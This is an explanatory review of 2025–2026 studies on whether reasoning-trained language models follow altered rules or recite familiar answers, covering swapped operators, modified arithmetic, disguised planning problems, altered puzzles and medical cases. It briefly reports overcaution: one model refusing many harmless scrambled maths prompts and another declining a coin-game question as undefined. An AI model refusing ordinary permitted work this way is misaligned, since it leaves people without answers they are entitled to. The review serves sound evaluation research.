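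Extra tokens don't show that the model was overriding a habit, though. A single token often covers several letters, so the model may need to spell out more of a word to find its second letter. On the other three pairs of tasks, the rare version took about as many tokens as the common one.

### Programs in which plus means minus

Giving a familiar symbol the opposite meaning is a stricter test than second-letter acronyms, which are unusual but don't contradict anything. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with a small programming language based on C. They gave each model a program and a complete set of formal rules for the language, and asked for the final value of every variable.

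In one variant, pairs of symbols swapped meanings, such as plus with minus, times with divide, and "less than" with "greater than", so the line `x = 7 + 2` sets `x` to 5. In a second variant, the operators and keywords kept their meanings but were written as letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in text. The table gives accuracy on 162 short programs adapted from human-written code, with the rules written in a notation called K. QwQ-32B is a reasoning-trained model from Alibaba.

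| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | Drop (points) | New symbols | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 3 | 94% | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 20 | 94% | 5 |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 71% | 27 | 82% | 16 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 59 | 84% | 16 |
| R1 distillation of Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72 | 72% | 21 |
| R1 distillation of Llama 70B | 88% | 2% | 86 | 58% | 30 |
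| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason | 75% | 3% | 72 | 56% | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 29% | 4% | 25 | 12% | 17 |

Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 46 points when symbols had their usual meanings but didn't raise it when the meanings were swapped. The R1 distillation of the same model did no better with swapped meanings, even though it judged syllogisms almost equally well whether or not their conclusions were true. So a model can learn to set aside its beliefs about a conclusion without being able to ignore the usual meaning of a plus sign.

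The notation used for the rules also made a large difference for some models. Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test with the same rules in another standard notation, which breaks each calculation into smaller steps. On swapped meanings, QwQ-32B fell from 71% to 7%, while o3-mini rose from 41% to 63%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini scored almost the same as before, at 98% and 79%.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with longer programs. These are its results and GPT-5-mini's on all three sets of programs, again in K notation:

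| Programs | Median length | Model | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from human-written code | 19 lines | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| | | GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Translated by a language model | 106 lines | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 85% | 91% |
| | | GPT-5-mini | 96% | 76% | 86% |
| Randomly generated | 794 lines | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 26% | 49% |
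| | | GPT-5-mini | 51% | 14% | 23% |

Swapping meanings lowers Gemini's score by 3 points on short programs and by 43 on long ones. A small chance of slipping at each step would produce this pattern, so the near-perfect score on short programs may be another ceiling effect. The long programs are also more deeply nested and harder under any rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the 43-point drop is due to habit.

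A follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), gave open models a much simpler task. They only had to say whether a program would run or stop with an error, and if it stopped, which rule it broke. On short programs in K notation, the R1 distillation of Qwen 32B scored 99% with the usual symbols, 77% when the symbols' meanings were swapped, and 98% with new symbols.

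Much of the 22-point drop could come from one kind of error. A sixth of the programs contain a division by zero, which the swapped language writes with a multiplication sign. A model that reads `3045 * 0` as multiplication would miss the error, and missing every such case would lower its score by about 17 points. Marinov and colleagues found that models recognized division by zero less often after the swap. But no model scored above 81% on these short programs with swapped meanings, even though several were nearly perfect with the usual ones. Wrong labels on the division programs would lower scores in the same way, so someone should check those labels before treating the drop as evidence that models follow the usual meanings out of habit.

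### Nine ways to change arithmetic

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, took simple calculations from a well-known set of school word problems and changed the arithmetic in nine ways. The usual answer to 123 + 10 is 133. Under each of the new rules it becomes:

| Rule | New answer |
|---|---|
| Plus means multiply | 1230 |
| Exchange the digits 1 and 2, in the question and then in the result | 133 |
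| Reverse the digits of every number, including the result | 223 |
| Move the last digit of every number to the front, including the result | 331 |
| Add 5 to the result | 138 |
| Make the result negative | −133 |
| Give the remainder after dividing the result by 11 | 1 |
| Replace the first number with the cosine of 60° | 10.5 |
| Write the result in base 8 | 205 |

The second rule happens to give the usual answer here. The same was true of about 20% of the problems, so a model that ignored the rules would still score about 20%.

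O'Brien and colleagues either stated the rule or left the model to work it out from solved examples. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano ran in their default thinking modes. The other two models in the table aren't reasoning-trained.

| Model | No rule, no examples | No rule, 512 examples | Rule, no examples | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9% | 65.2% | 83.5% | 86.6% |
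| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |

The first column gives a rough idea of GPT-5's usual accuracy. Without a rule or examples, a model can only do ordinary arithmetic, and GPT-5's score is close enough to the rate of coincidences to suggest that it does this arithmetic almost perfectly. If its usual accuracy is about 100%, its counterfactual drop is about 16 points with the rule alone and 4 points with the rule and examples.

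Unclear wording may explain much of the 16 points. For the last rule, the prompt says only that the numeral system was changed to base 8. If that means all the numbers are in base 8, then 123 + 10 is still 133, but the answer key gives 205. The prompt also tells the model to answer "using decimal numbers only". This rule accounts for a ninth of the problem types, and solved examples would make its meaning clear. That would help explain why examples raised GPT-5's score by almost 13 points even when it already had the rule, and why three quite different models all scored between 81% and 84% without examples.

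The models differ much more when they have to work out the rule from examples. GPT-5 scored 87.2%, while Qwen2.5 72B scored 51.1%. Training on mathematics doesn't necessarily help. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while a version specialized for mathematics scored 20.4%, about what it would get by ignoring the examples.

### Recognizing a change and working out its consequences

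Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, test separately whether a model identifies a change and whether it can infer the result. They divide counterfactual reasoning into four stages: identify the relevant variables, connect causes to effects, identify what has changed, and infer the new outcome. At each stage, the model receives the correct answers to the earlier ones.

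Most of the 11 datasets ask what would have happened in some other situation, which is the older sense of "counterfactual", but one consists of Wu and colleagues' arithmetic in different number bases. Across the datasets, models were generally good at connecting causes to effects and at identifying the change, but much worse at inferring its consequences. On the arithmetic, GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100 for the final outcome, o4-mini 80.9, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4 and the thinking version of Qwen3 235B 63.2.

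These scores measure overlap with the expected answer, not plain accuracy. Yang and colleagues give no scores for the same sums in base 10, so there is no baseline for measuring a drop. Gemini's 65.4 is hard to reconcile with its 97% on short programs with swapped operators, and Llama 4 Maverick, which isn't reasoning-trained, scored higher, at 70.6. The contrast between stages is probably more reliable than the scores. It fits Wu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 could state a changed rule much more reliably than it could apply it.

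### Planning problems with meaningless names

In a planning problem, the solver must find a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as blocks stacked in a certain order. The names of the actions and objects help a person understand the problem, but a conventional planning program ignores them. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight types, then replaced every name with a random string. The formal rules stayed the same, and every prompt included them in full. Models couldn't use outside tools.

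| Model | Ordinary names | Random names | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.1% | 64.2% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.7% | 56.4% | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 | 56.9% | 42.2% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7% | 39.4% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 25.8% | 17.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 5.6 |

GPT-4.1, the only model here without reasoning training, has a small drop because it solved few of the original problems, and it solved none of those once they were disguised. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many of the disguised problems as the best conventional planner in the comparison. It used many more reasoning tokens on them, as o1-preview did on rare tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

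Recognizing familiar problems despite their random names doesn't seem to have mattered much to Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. In its reasoning, the model regularly recognized four of the eight problem types from their structure, including the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld, and could then have used prior knowledge of them. But with random names, it solved seven fewer problems in those four types and also seven fewer in the four it never recognized.

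Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld problems with random names (39 of 45) than with ordinary ones (35). *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also reports that the model performs well on a disguised version of Blocksworld. On easier problems, the gap between ordinary and disguised versions may be too small to see. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), the smaller Gemini 3 Flash averages about 97% over four sets of planning problems, two of them disguised.

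The random names in disguised planning problems are more like Thimmaiah and colleagues' new symbols than their swapped ones, because random names remove a helpful clue without suggesting a wrong answer. A good score on these problems is therefore weaker evidence than a good score with swapped symbols that a model can follow a rule that contradicts the usual one.

### Mathematics in scrambled text

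A model may also have to follow an unusual rule just to read the question. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. Each problem kept its original answer, and the prompt explained how to undo the change whenever that wasn't obvious.

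GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, lost an average of 3% across the 13 changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two open reasoning-trained models lost more, with the thinking version of Qwen3 30B losing 47% and Nvidia's Nemotron 7B losing 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts.

Habit doesn't seem to explain the pattern of failures. One of the changes redefines words, so that "most" means "least", and all the models coped relatively well with this. The open models failed when they had to put individual letters back in order. Qwen3 scored 16% when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid and about 1% when it ran up and down the columns, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% and 65%. Reordering letters is hard for a model that reads text as tokens, though a person could do it easily with a pencil.

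Long answers may also have lowered the scores. Golikov and colleagues stopped each answer at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. On one change, Nemotron wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved nothing, so it probably hit the limit on many problems. In a separate test, they gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. A model may therefore do worse at the mathematics after writing out a long decoding, even if the decoding is perfect.

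### Are the variants simply harder?

Someone who has used plus signs all their life would also make mistakes if plus suddenly meant minus. A drop in accuracy might show only that the model has had less practice with the new rule, not that it is reciting memorized answers instead of reasoning. Golikov and colleagues' results strengthen this objection because they show how much accuracy a model can lose even when the mathematics hasn't changed.

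Comprehension checks address one version of the objection, that the models didn't understand the rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models to pick the formal rule that matched a description, and the description that matched a rule, from five choices each time. Most models were close to perfect, including on the swapped rules. But each question covered only one rule, so passing the check doesn't show that a model can follow dozens of rules over hundreds of steps, where practice would matter most.

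A better answer is to compare two equally unfamiliar variants, only one of which conflicts with habit. The swapped meanings and new symbols come close to this. If lack of practice caused the whole drop, the new symbols should be at least as hard, since models have hardly ever seen them and they make the programs longer in tokens. Yet on short programs in K notation, scores were higher with new symbols than with swapped meanings, by 43 points for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5-mini and 56 for the R1 distillation of Llama 70B. Those differences are hard to explain without some interference from the usual meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3 points lower with new symbols on short programs but 23 points higher on the longest ones, so the usual meanings still interfere for that model too.

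Most models in Marinov and colleagues' follow-up did worse with new symbols than with swapped meanings, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But the two conditions are less evenly matched in that test. Two of its five kinds of error involve the keywords `break` and `continue`, which the new symbols disguised and the swap left unchanged. The new symbols reduced recognition of those errors the most.

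Renaming is another way to hold difficulty constant. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the terms that describe a Blocksworld problem while keeping the same possible moves and shortest solutions. The language model they tested produced valid plans for 67.5% of problems with the original terms and 40.0% with all of them replaced. Longer solutions can't explain the extra failures, but the difficulty of keeping track of meaningless terms could, even though the renaming makes no difference to a planning program.

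The most direct evidence of recitation is a wrong answer that would have been right under the usual rule, such as "rszx" in the cipher example. O'Brien and colleagues counted these answers for Qwen2.5 72B when it had to infer the rule. With more examples, it gave the usual answer less often and more often tried the new rule but got it wrong. For exchanged and reversed digits, it still often gave the usual answer after 512 examples. The same count for reasoning-trained models on swapped programs would show how many of their errors come from using a symbol's old meaning rather than from other mistakes.

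Letting a model run code would be another way to separate these causes. In Python, `int("27", 9) + int("62", 9)` reads both numbers as base 9 and gives 81, which is 100 in base 9. The model only has to write the unusual rule into the code, and the computer then applies it correctly. If a model succeeds with code and fails without it, it understands the rule but can't apply it consistently in writing. If it also fails with code, it has probably misunderstood the rule or written the usual one into the program. Success with code doesn't show that the model could follow the unusual rule without it, so a test of reasoning should report results with and without code. For someone who just needs the right answer, running code is probably better, especially on problems as long as the 794-line programs.

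## Do reasoning-trained models notice when a familiar puzzle has been altered?

Reasoning-trained models often don't notice when a familiar puzzle has been altered. The best ones from early 2025 solved about 86% of a set of familiar puzzles, but fewer than a third of the same puzzles after a small edit they weren't told about. Thinking mode barely changed their scores on the edited versions, and in another test it lowered them. Some 2026 models do a little better than their predecessors on related trick questions, but others notice the catch and then answer as if they hadn't.

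This is a worse record than on openly stated rule changes, which the best models mostly follow on short problems.

### One changed word

The following pair of puzzles differs by one word:

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A boat does 15 km/h in still water and the current is 3 km/h. The boat spends 8 hours **sailing** downstream from A to B. | The same, but the boat spends 8 hours **drifting** from A to B. |
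| Distance from A to B | (15 + 3) × 8 = 144 km | 3 × 8 = 24 km |
| Speed on the way back | 15 − 3 = 12 km/h | 12 km/h |
| Time to return | 12 hours | 2 hours |

OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours both times. In its working for the altered version, it gave the boat a downstream speed of 18 km/h, as if the engine had been running.

The pair comes from *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test called RoR-Bench. Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles, mostly from online brain-teaser collections and puzzle sets for children. They then changed as few words as possible so that each puzzle needed a different method, and changing only the numbers didn't count. This produced 158 pairs of Chinese text puzzles and 57 pairs about pictures. Each model answered every text puzzle five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key.

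| Model | Originals | Altered | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 63.8 |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 56.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 85.9% | 24.9% | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking | 81.9% | 23.8% | 58.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, not thinking | 73.7% | 21.4% | 52.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 80.0% | 25.1% | 55.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not thinking | 77.3% | 26.8% | 50.5 |
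| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9% | 18.7% | 53.2 |

Thinking raised Gemini's score on the altered puzzles by only 2.4 points and lowered Claude's by 1.8, although dual-process theory would predict that thinking helps here, since the remembered answer comes to mind first. R1, which DeepSeek trained from V3, scored 15 points higher than V3 on the originals but only 4 points higher on the altered versions. The drop from original to altered puzzles is larger for the thinking models mainly because they did better on the originals.

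Across all the models, scores on the original and altered puzzles had a correlation of about 0.72, so models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the altered versions. But in a straight-line fit to the published scores, every 10 extra points on the originals went with only 2.4 extra points on the altered puzzles. The fit predicts that a model with a perfect score on the originals would still solve only about 27% of the altered ones.

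With five attempts at each altered puzzle, o1 failed every attempt on 57% of them and R1 on 65%, so bad luck on single attempts doesn't explain the failures.

Thirty-two of the altered puzzles have no solution, including one that involves finding a ball of different weight with an inaccurate balance. Models were especially bad at these. R1 recognized that there was no solution 3% of the time and o1 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 11% of the time without thinking and 2.5% with it. But these puzzles account for little of the overall drop. Without them, R1's score on the altered puzzles would be about 28% and o1's 34%.

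Results on the picture puzzles suggest a possible cause, which is that recognizing a puzzle may help a model only when the puzzle is unchanged. Many of these puzzles use famous optical illusions, and o1 scored 90% on the originals but 19% on the altered versions. Yan and colleagues noticed that o1 and two other OpenAI models often named the illusion in their answers, while Claude models usually didn't. The Claude models did worse on the originals but scored 34% to 38% on the altered versions.

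Some of the measured drop has other causes. Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could already solve, which inflates the scores in the first column, and they didn't match the two versions for difficulty. However, many of the altered puzzles, such as the drifting boat, are easier than the originals. Marking is another source of error, because GPT-4o, which marked the answers, tended to conclude that the altered puzzle was wrong unless it was firmly told not to question the answer key.

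### Competition problems with an extra condition

A second test found that thinking can lower scores. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of modified problems. The first came from AIME competition problems and MATH500, a collection of mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini proposed five unusual conditions for each of 220 problems. After o4-mini and a human checker filtered the 1,100 proposals, 84 problems remained. One AIME problem, for example, asks for the probability that a runner wins exactly five of six races. A proposed variant has just one race, which the runner wins, and asks for the probability of winning exactly one.

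The second set contains 80 versions of ten classic puzzles, edited to make the answer trivial. In one, you have to measure 3 gallons of water using jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons, so you only need to fill the 3-gallon jug.

Jang and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning, either by switching thinking mode on and off or by pairing a reasoning-trained model with the ordinary model behind it. These are the plain accuracies, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem:

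| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Modified AIME | Modified MATH500 | Trivial puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% | 67.7% → 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.6% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% | 64.5% → 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% | 73.3% → 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% | 65.9% → 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 45.6% → 39.7% | 47.0% → 38.0% | 54.0% → 50.5% |
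| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 45.8% → 42.5% | 40.9% → 34.8% | 30.2% → 38.4% |

The reasoning version did worse in 17 of these 18 comparisons. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but the drops for the two Qwen3 models, and for Claude on the puzzles, are far larger than that. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost nothing on the puzzles, so reasoning doesn't have this effect on every model.

The mathematics results are somewhat suspect, because three of the six sample problems that Jang and colleagues print have faulty answers. One asks when (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equals 2. The answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another asks for the least possible value of a sum in which one number need only be greater than 1, so there is no least value. In the third, the key gives a minimum of 1/36, although 1/84 is possible. Faulty keys like the first two penalize a model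 for checking its work, which could make thinking look worse than it is.

The trivial puzzles don't depend on such calculations, and Qwen3-32B and Claude lost the most points on them. But their design also favors quick answers, since an obvious answer is always the right one. RoR-Bench's altered puzzles often need some working out, which may be why thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 20 points on the trivial puzzles and by less than 2 on RoR-Bench. The 80 trivial puzzles are also versions of only ten underlying puzzles, so they carry less information than 80 separate puzzles would.

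### Conditions that the model reads and then drops

A model can notice that a puzzle has been altered and still get it wrong. Jang and colleagues describe cases in which a model states the new condition in its chain of thought and then discards it. One case alters Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, in which pairs of rabbits breed every month and the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as too trivial, decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and worked out the Fibonacci numbers.

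Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three types:

- **Interpretation overload.** The model considers several readings of a clear condition and settles on one that restores the familiar problem, as it did with the rabbits.
- **Input distrust.** The model decides that the condition must be a typing or translation error. When a prompt stated that a puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a model took "not" for a mistake and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
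- **Partial attention.** The model uses only some of the conditions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

To find out where the reasoning goes wrong, they split each chain of thought into paragraphs and used a text-similarity measure to compare each paragraph with two worked solutions, one to the original problem and one to the modified version. Accuracy changed little until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs also rose as the reasoning went on.

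The chain of thought seems to start with the problem as written and drift towards the familiar one. McCoy and colleagues suspected a similar drift towards probable text in o1-preview. Dual-process theory would suggest a slightly different failure, in which a person settles on an answer and then looks for reasons to support it. However, similarity between paragraphs is a crude measure, because a model that mentions the familiar solution in order to reject it would also look contaminated.

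It is harder to say how often models understand the condition before dropping it. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt reflected the modified problem. Qwen3-32B with thinking passed this check in 96% of its attempts at the trivial puzzles, but got only 38% of those right. However, an attempt could pass if any part of it resembled any step of the correct solution, so restating the question might sometimes have been enough.

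### Unstable answers to equivalent questions

Models can also give different answers to two versions of a problem when neither is famous and nothing important has changed. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues studied this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), using what they call Alice in Wonderland problems. In the first, Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself.

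That problem became public in May 2024, so they tested reasoning-trained models on newer problems. In one, Alice has male and female friends who are all friends with each other, and the question is how many female friends one of the men has. The six versions differ only in the numbers and in whether the men or the women are mentioned first.

Reasoning-trained models did much better than conventional ones. Averaged over three such problems, the largest conventional models scored well below 20%, while most reasoning-trained models with 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%. But accuracy still varied widely between versions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on the friends problem, although it scores 80% on AIME problems, which are far harder for people. The R1 distillation of Qwen 32B scored 73% on AIME but 0.3% on the friends problem.

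o1-preview was the most stable and scored above 70% overall. Even so, on a problem about circles of colleagues it got less than 60% on one version and more than 80% on another. The only difference between those versions was a single number.

Changing the number of friends doesn't change the method, so a model can't fail here by missing an edit. The results show why a model shouldn't be judged by one altered puzzle, since it might have failed an equivalent version of the original too. Instability between equivalent versions can't explain the RoR-Bench results, because it should favor the altered version about as often as the original, and these differences would largely cancel out over 158 pairs.

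Nezhurina and colleagues also found that a test can become unreliable once it is published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the first Alice problem, solved nearly every version of it but did badly on a closely related problem that wasn't yet public. They reproduced this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the first problem. A high score on a well-known altered puzzle may therefore mean only that the model has learned the new answer as well as the old one.

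### Did the models take the edit for a typing error?

A charitable explanation for these failures is that the model takes the alteration for a typing error. A helpful assistant often has to work out what people meant, so a model given a slightly odd version of a famous puzzle might reasonably answer the famous one.

Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a "forced correct" prompt, which assured the model that the problem was correct and told it to follow the problem's literal meaning.

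| Model | Altered, plain prompt | Altered, forced correct | Originals, plain prompt | Originals, forced correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 29.9% | 41.0% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 24.9% | 31.0% | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.7% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 26.6% | 37.2% | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 20.9% | 31.9% | 81.9% | 44.4% |

The instruction recovered about a fifth of o1's drop, a tenth of o3-mini's and a seventeenth of R1's. Across all models, it raised scores on the altered puzzles by about 5 points and lowered scores on the originals by about 3. Much of the loss on the originals came from Gemini 2.0 Pro, which became too literal. For example, when asked whether a coin game was fair, it declined to answer because the puzzle didn't define "fair". The reasoning-trained models lost very little on the originals, and o1 and o3-mini lost nothing.

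Some of the failures are hard to explain as the model correcting a suspected typing error. In one puzzle, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive in opposite directions, and the question is when they will meet. GPT-4.5 fairly pointed out that cars driving towards each other also travel in opposite directions, so Yan and colleagues wrote a version in which the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west. That wording is unlikely to be a typing error, but o1 still failed. With the boat puzzle, o1 missed the change when the boat was "drifting" and when it was "floating", but noticed it when the question used both words, which looks more like overlooking the change than deliberately correcting the user.

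Showing the model the original puzzle and its solution first should make the edit easy to spot. Doing so raised o1's score on the altered puzzles to 38%, and adding the forced-correct prompt raised it to 49%. R1 reached only 29% with both.

Jang and colleagues got a larger effect by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors. The best of three wordings raised its accuracy on the modified AIME problems from 30% to 43%, about what the model scored without thinking, and did not lower its accuracy on the original problems. The other two helped less. With 34 problems and four attempts at each, these figures are rough, but they suggest that thinking lowers this model's accuracy in good part because the model distrusts the question.

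Neither experiment can fully rule out that the models suspected typing errors, because a model may disbelieve the assurance too. The model that solved the Tower of Hanoi was explicitly told that it shouldn't, and dismissed the statement as a mistake. Still, most of the loss on RoR-Bench remained after the assurance, so suspected typing errors probably explain less than half of it.

It is reasonable for a model to correct the user when the question makes little sense as written and a small change would fix it. The question about the cars driving apart is an example, since asking when they will meet implies that they do. Even then, the model should say what it has assumed. It could answer that the cars never meet as described, but would meet after about 2.3 hours if they drove towards each other. The drifting boat question makes sense as written, so the model has no such reason to change it.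 If a question concerned a medical dose or a contract, silently replacing an unusual condition with the usual one could do harm.

### Altered medical cases

Medical case descriptions can be altered in ways that are hard to mistake for typing errors. For *MedEinst* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues made 5,383 pairs of case descriptions covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is a typical presentation of one disease. The second keeps most of the description but replaces the findings that distinguish this disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis changes. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for a familiar solution getting in the way of a better one.

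Chen and colleagues tested 17 systems on pairs of medical cases. Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is how often a model that diagnoses the first case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the second, where it is wrong. This excludes pairs where the model lacked the medical knowledge to diagnose the first case. They describe the rates for leading models as severe, despite high accuracy on the first cases.

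Chen and colleagues also examined GPT-5's errors. In about 35% of them, GPT-5 ignored the decisive findings. In another 43%, it mentioned the findings but didn't analyse them enough, and in 22% it explained them away to fit the familiar diagnosis. Chen and colleagues describe the last two figures as shares of the errors in which GPT-5 acknowledged the findings, but all three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all its errors. Either way, GPT-5 mentioned the changed evidence in most of its errors and still gave the old diagnosis.

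Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96% of them sound. However, Chen and colleagues deliberately started from hard cases, in which the two diseases were almost equally probable, so a wrong answer could sometimes reflect a close judgement instead of habit. The task also resembles an altered puzzle only loosely, because the model has to resist its general picture of what a disease looks like rather than a remembered answer to a famous case.

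### The car wash and other trick questions

Several 2026 studies use a question that doesn't require altering a familiar puzzle. You want to wash your car, and the car wash is 100 meters away. Should you walk or drive? People usually walk short distances, but the car has to get there too.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 this question 20 times with a plain prompt, and it never recommended driving. When told where the car was parked, along with other details about the user and the car, it recommended driving 30% of the time. A prompt that made the model describe the situation and the task before choosing an action raised this to 85%, presumably because stating that the task is to wash the car makes it obvious that the car has to be there. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tried the structured prompt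 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model was right all 100 times when it had only that prompt, but between 0% and 30% of the time when the same instructions were part of a long prompt written for a commercial product.

One question is a narrow basis for judging a model, and this one is now well known. *BrainBench* (2026) has a whole category of questions with a hidden physical constraint, on which models average 40%. The largest set comes from Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. Their SaliTrap test has 1,145 requests that can't work, such as planning to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, surrounded by prices, distances and times that invite a calculation. They sorted the answers by whether the model pointed out the problem and whether it went ahead anyway:

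| Model | Noticed and declined | Noticed but went ahead | Went ahead without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 49.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |

Adding the first two columns gives a rough measure of how often each model noticed the problem, and it changes the ranking. GLM-5.1 noticed 71% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 68%, but GLM-5.1 usually carried on regardless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro noticed more often than the older R1 (48% against 40%) but declined less often. When Wu, Xue and colleagues asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, models that had noticed the problem and gone ahead could often state the fact correctly, so in those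 cases they had failed to act on knowledge they had.

The low scores exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the test's makers kept rewriting requests until a strong reasoning model failed on them. The scoring is also strict, since a model that warns the user and then does the requested sum counts as failing, though some users might prefer that answer.

### How far the losses have shrunk

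No single figure measures the progress since 2025, because the 2026 tests use different questions. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), for example, uses riddles rewritten to remove the trick, and SaliTrap's requests aren't edited versions of familiar puzzles. The clearest sign of improvement is on SaliTrap, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 10 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.4. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 9 points lower than the much older R1, so not every company's models have improved.

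Models also still recited famous answers in some 2026 tests. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version in which switching is the wrong choice, and several models still recommended it. The study also disguised other classic probability puzzles without changing their structure. Models that were almost perfect on the familiar versions did more than 20% worse on average on the disguised ones.

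Running RoR-Bench on current models would give a more direct comparison with 2025, but its puzzles have been public since April of that year. Given what happened with the first Alice problem, a high score would be convincing only if the models did equally well on newly altered puzzles.

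## Does the improvement come from training or from thinking longer, and can longer thinking hurt?

On syllogisms, most of the improvement seems to come from the text a model writes before answering. The effect of training by itself is much less clear. One study tested reinforcement-trained models on counterfactual problems but didn't test the same models before training. Longer thinking can also hurt, most clearly when a question contains distracting details or depends on a pattern that is hard to put into words. Other reports of harm are weaker because they rely on correlations or because an output limit may have cut off the longest answers.

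### Separating training from thinking

Switching thinking on and off in a single model shows the effect of the chain of thought. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, without a chain of thought either time.

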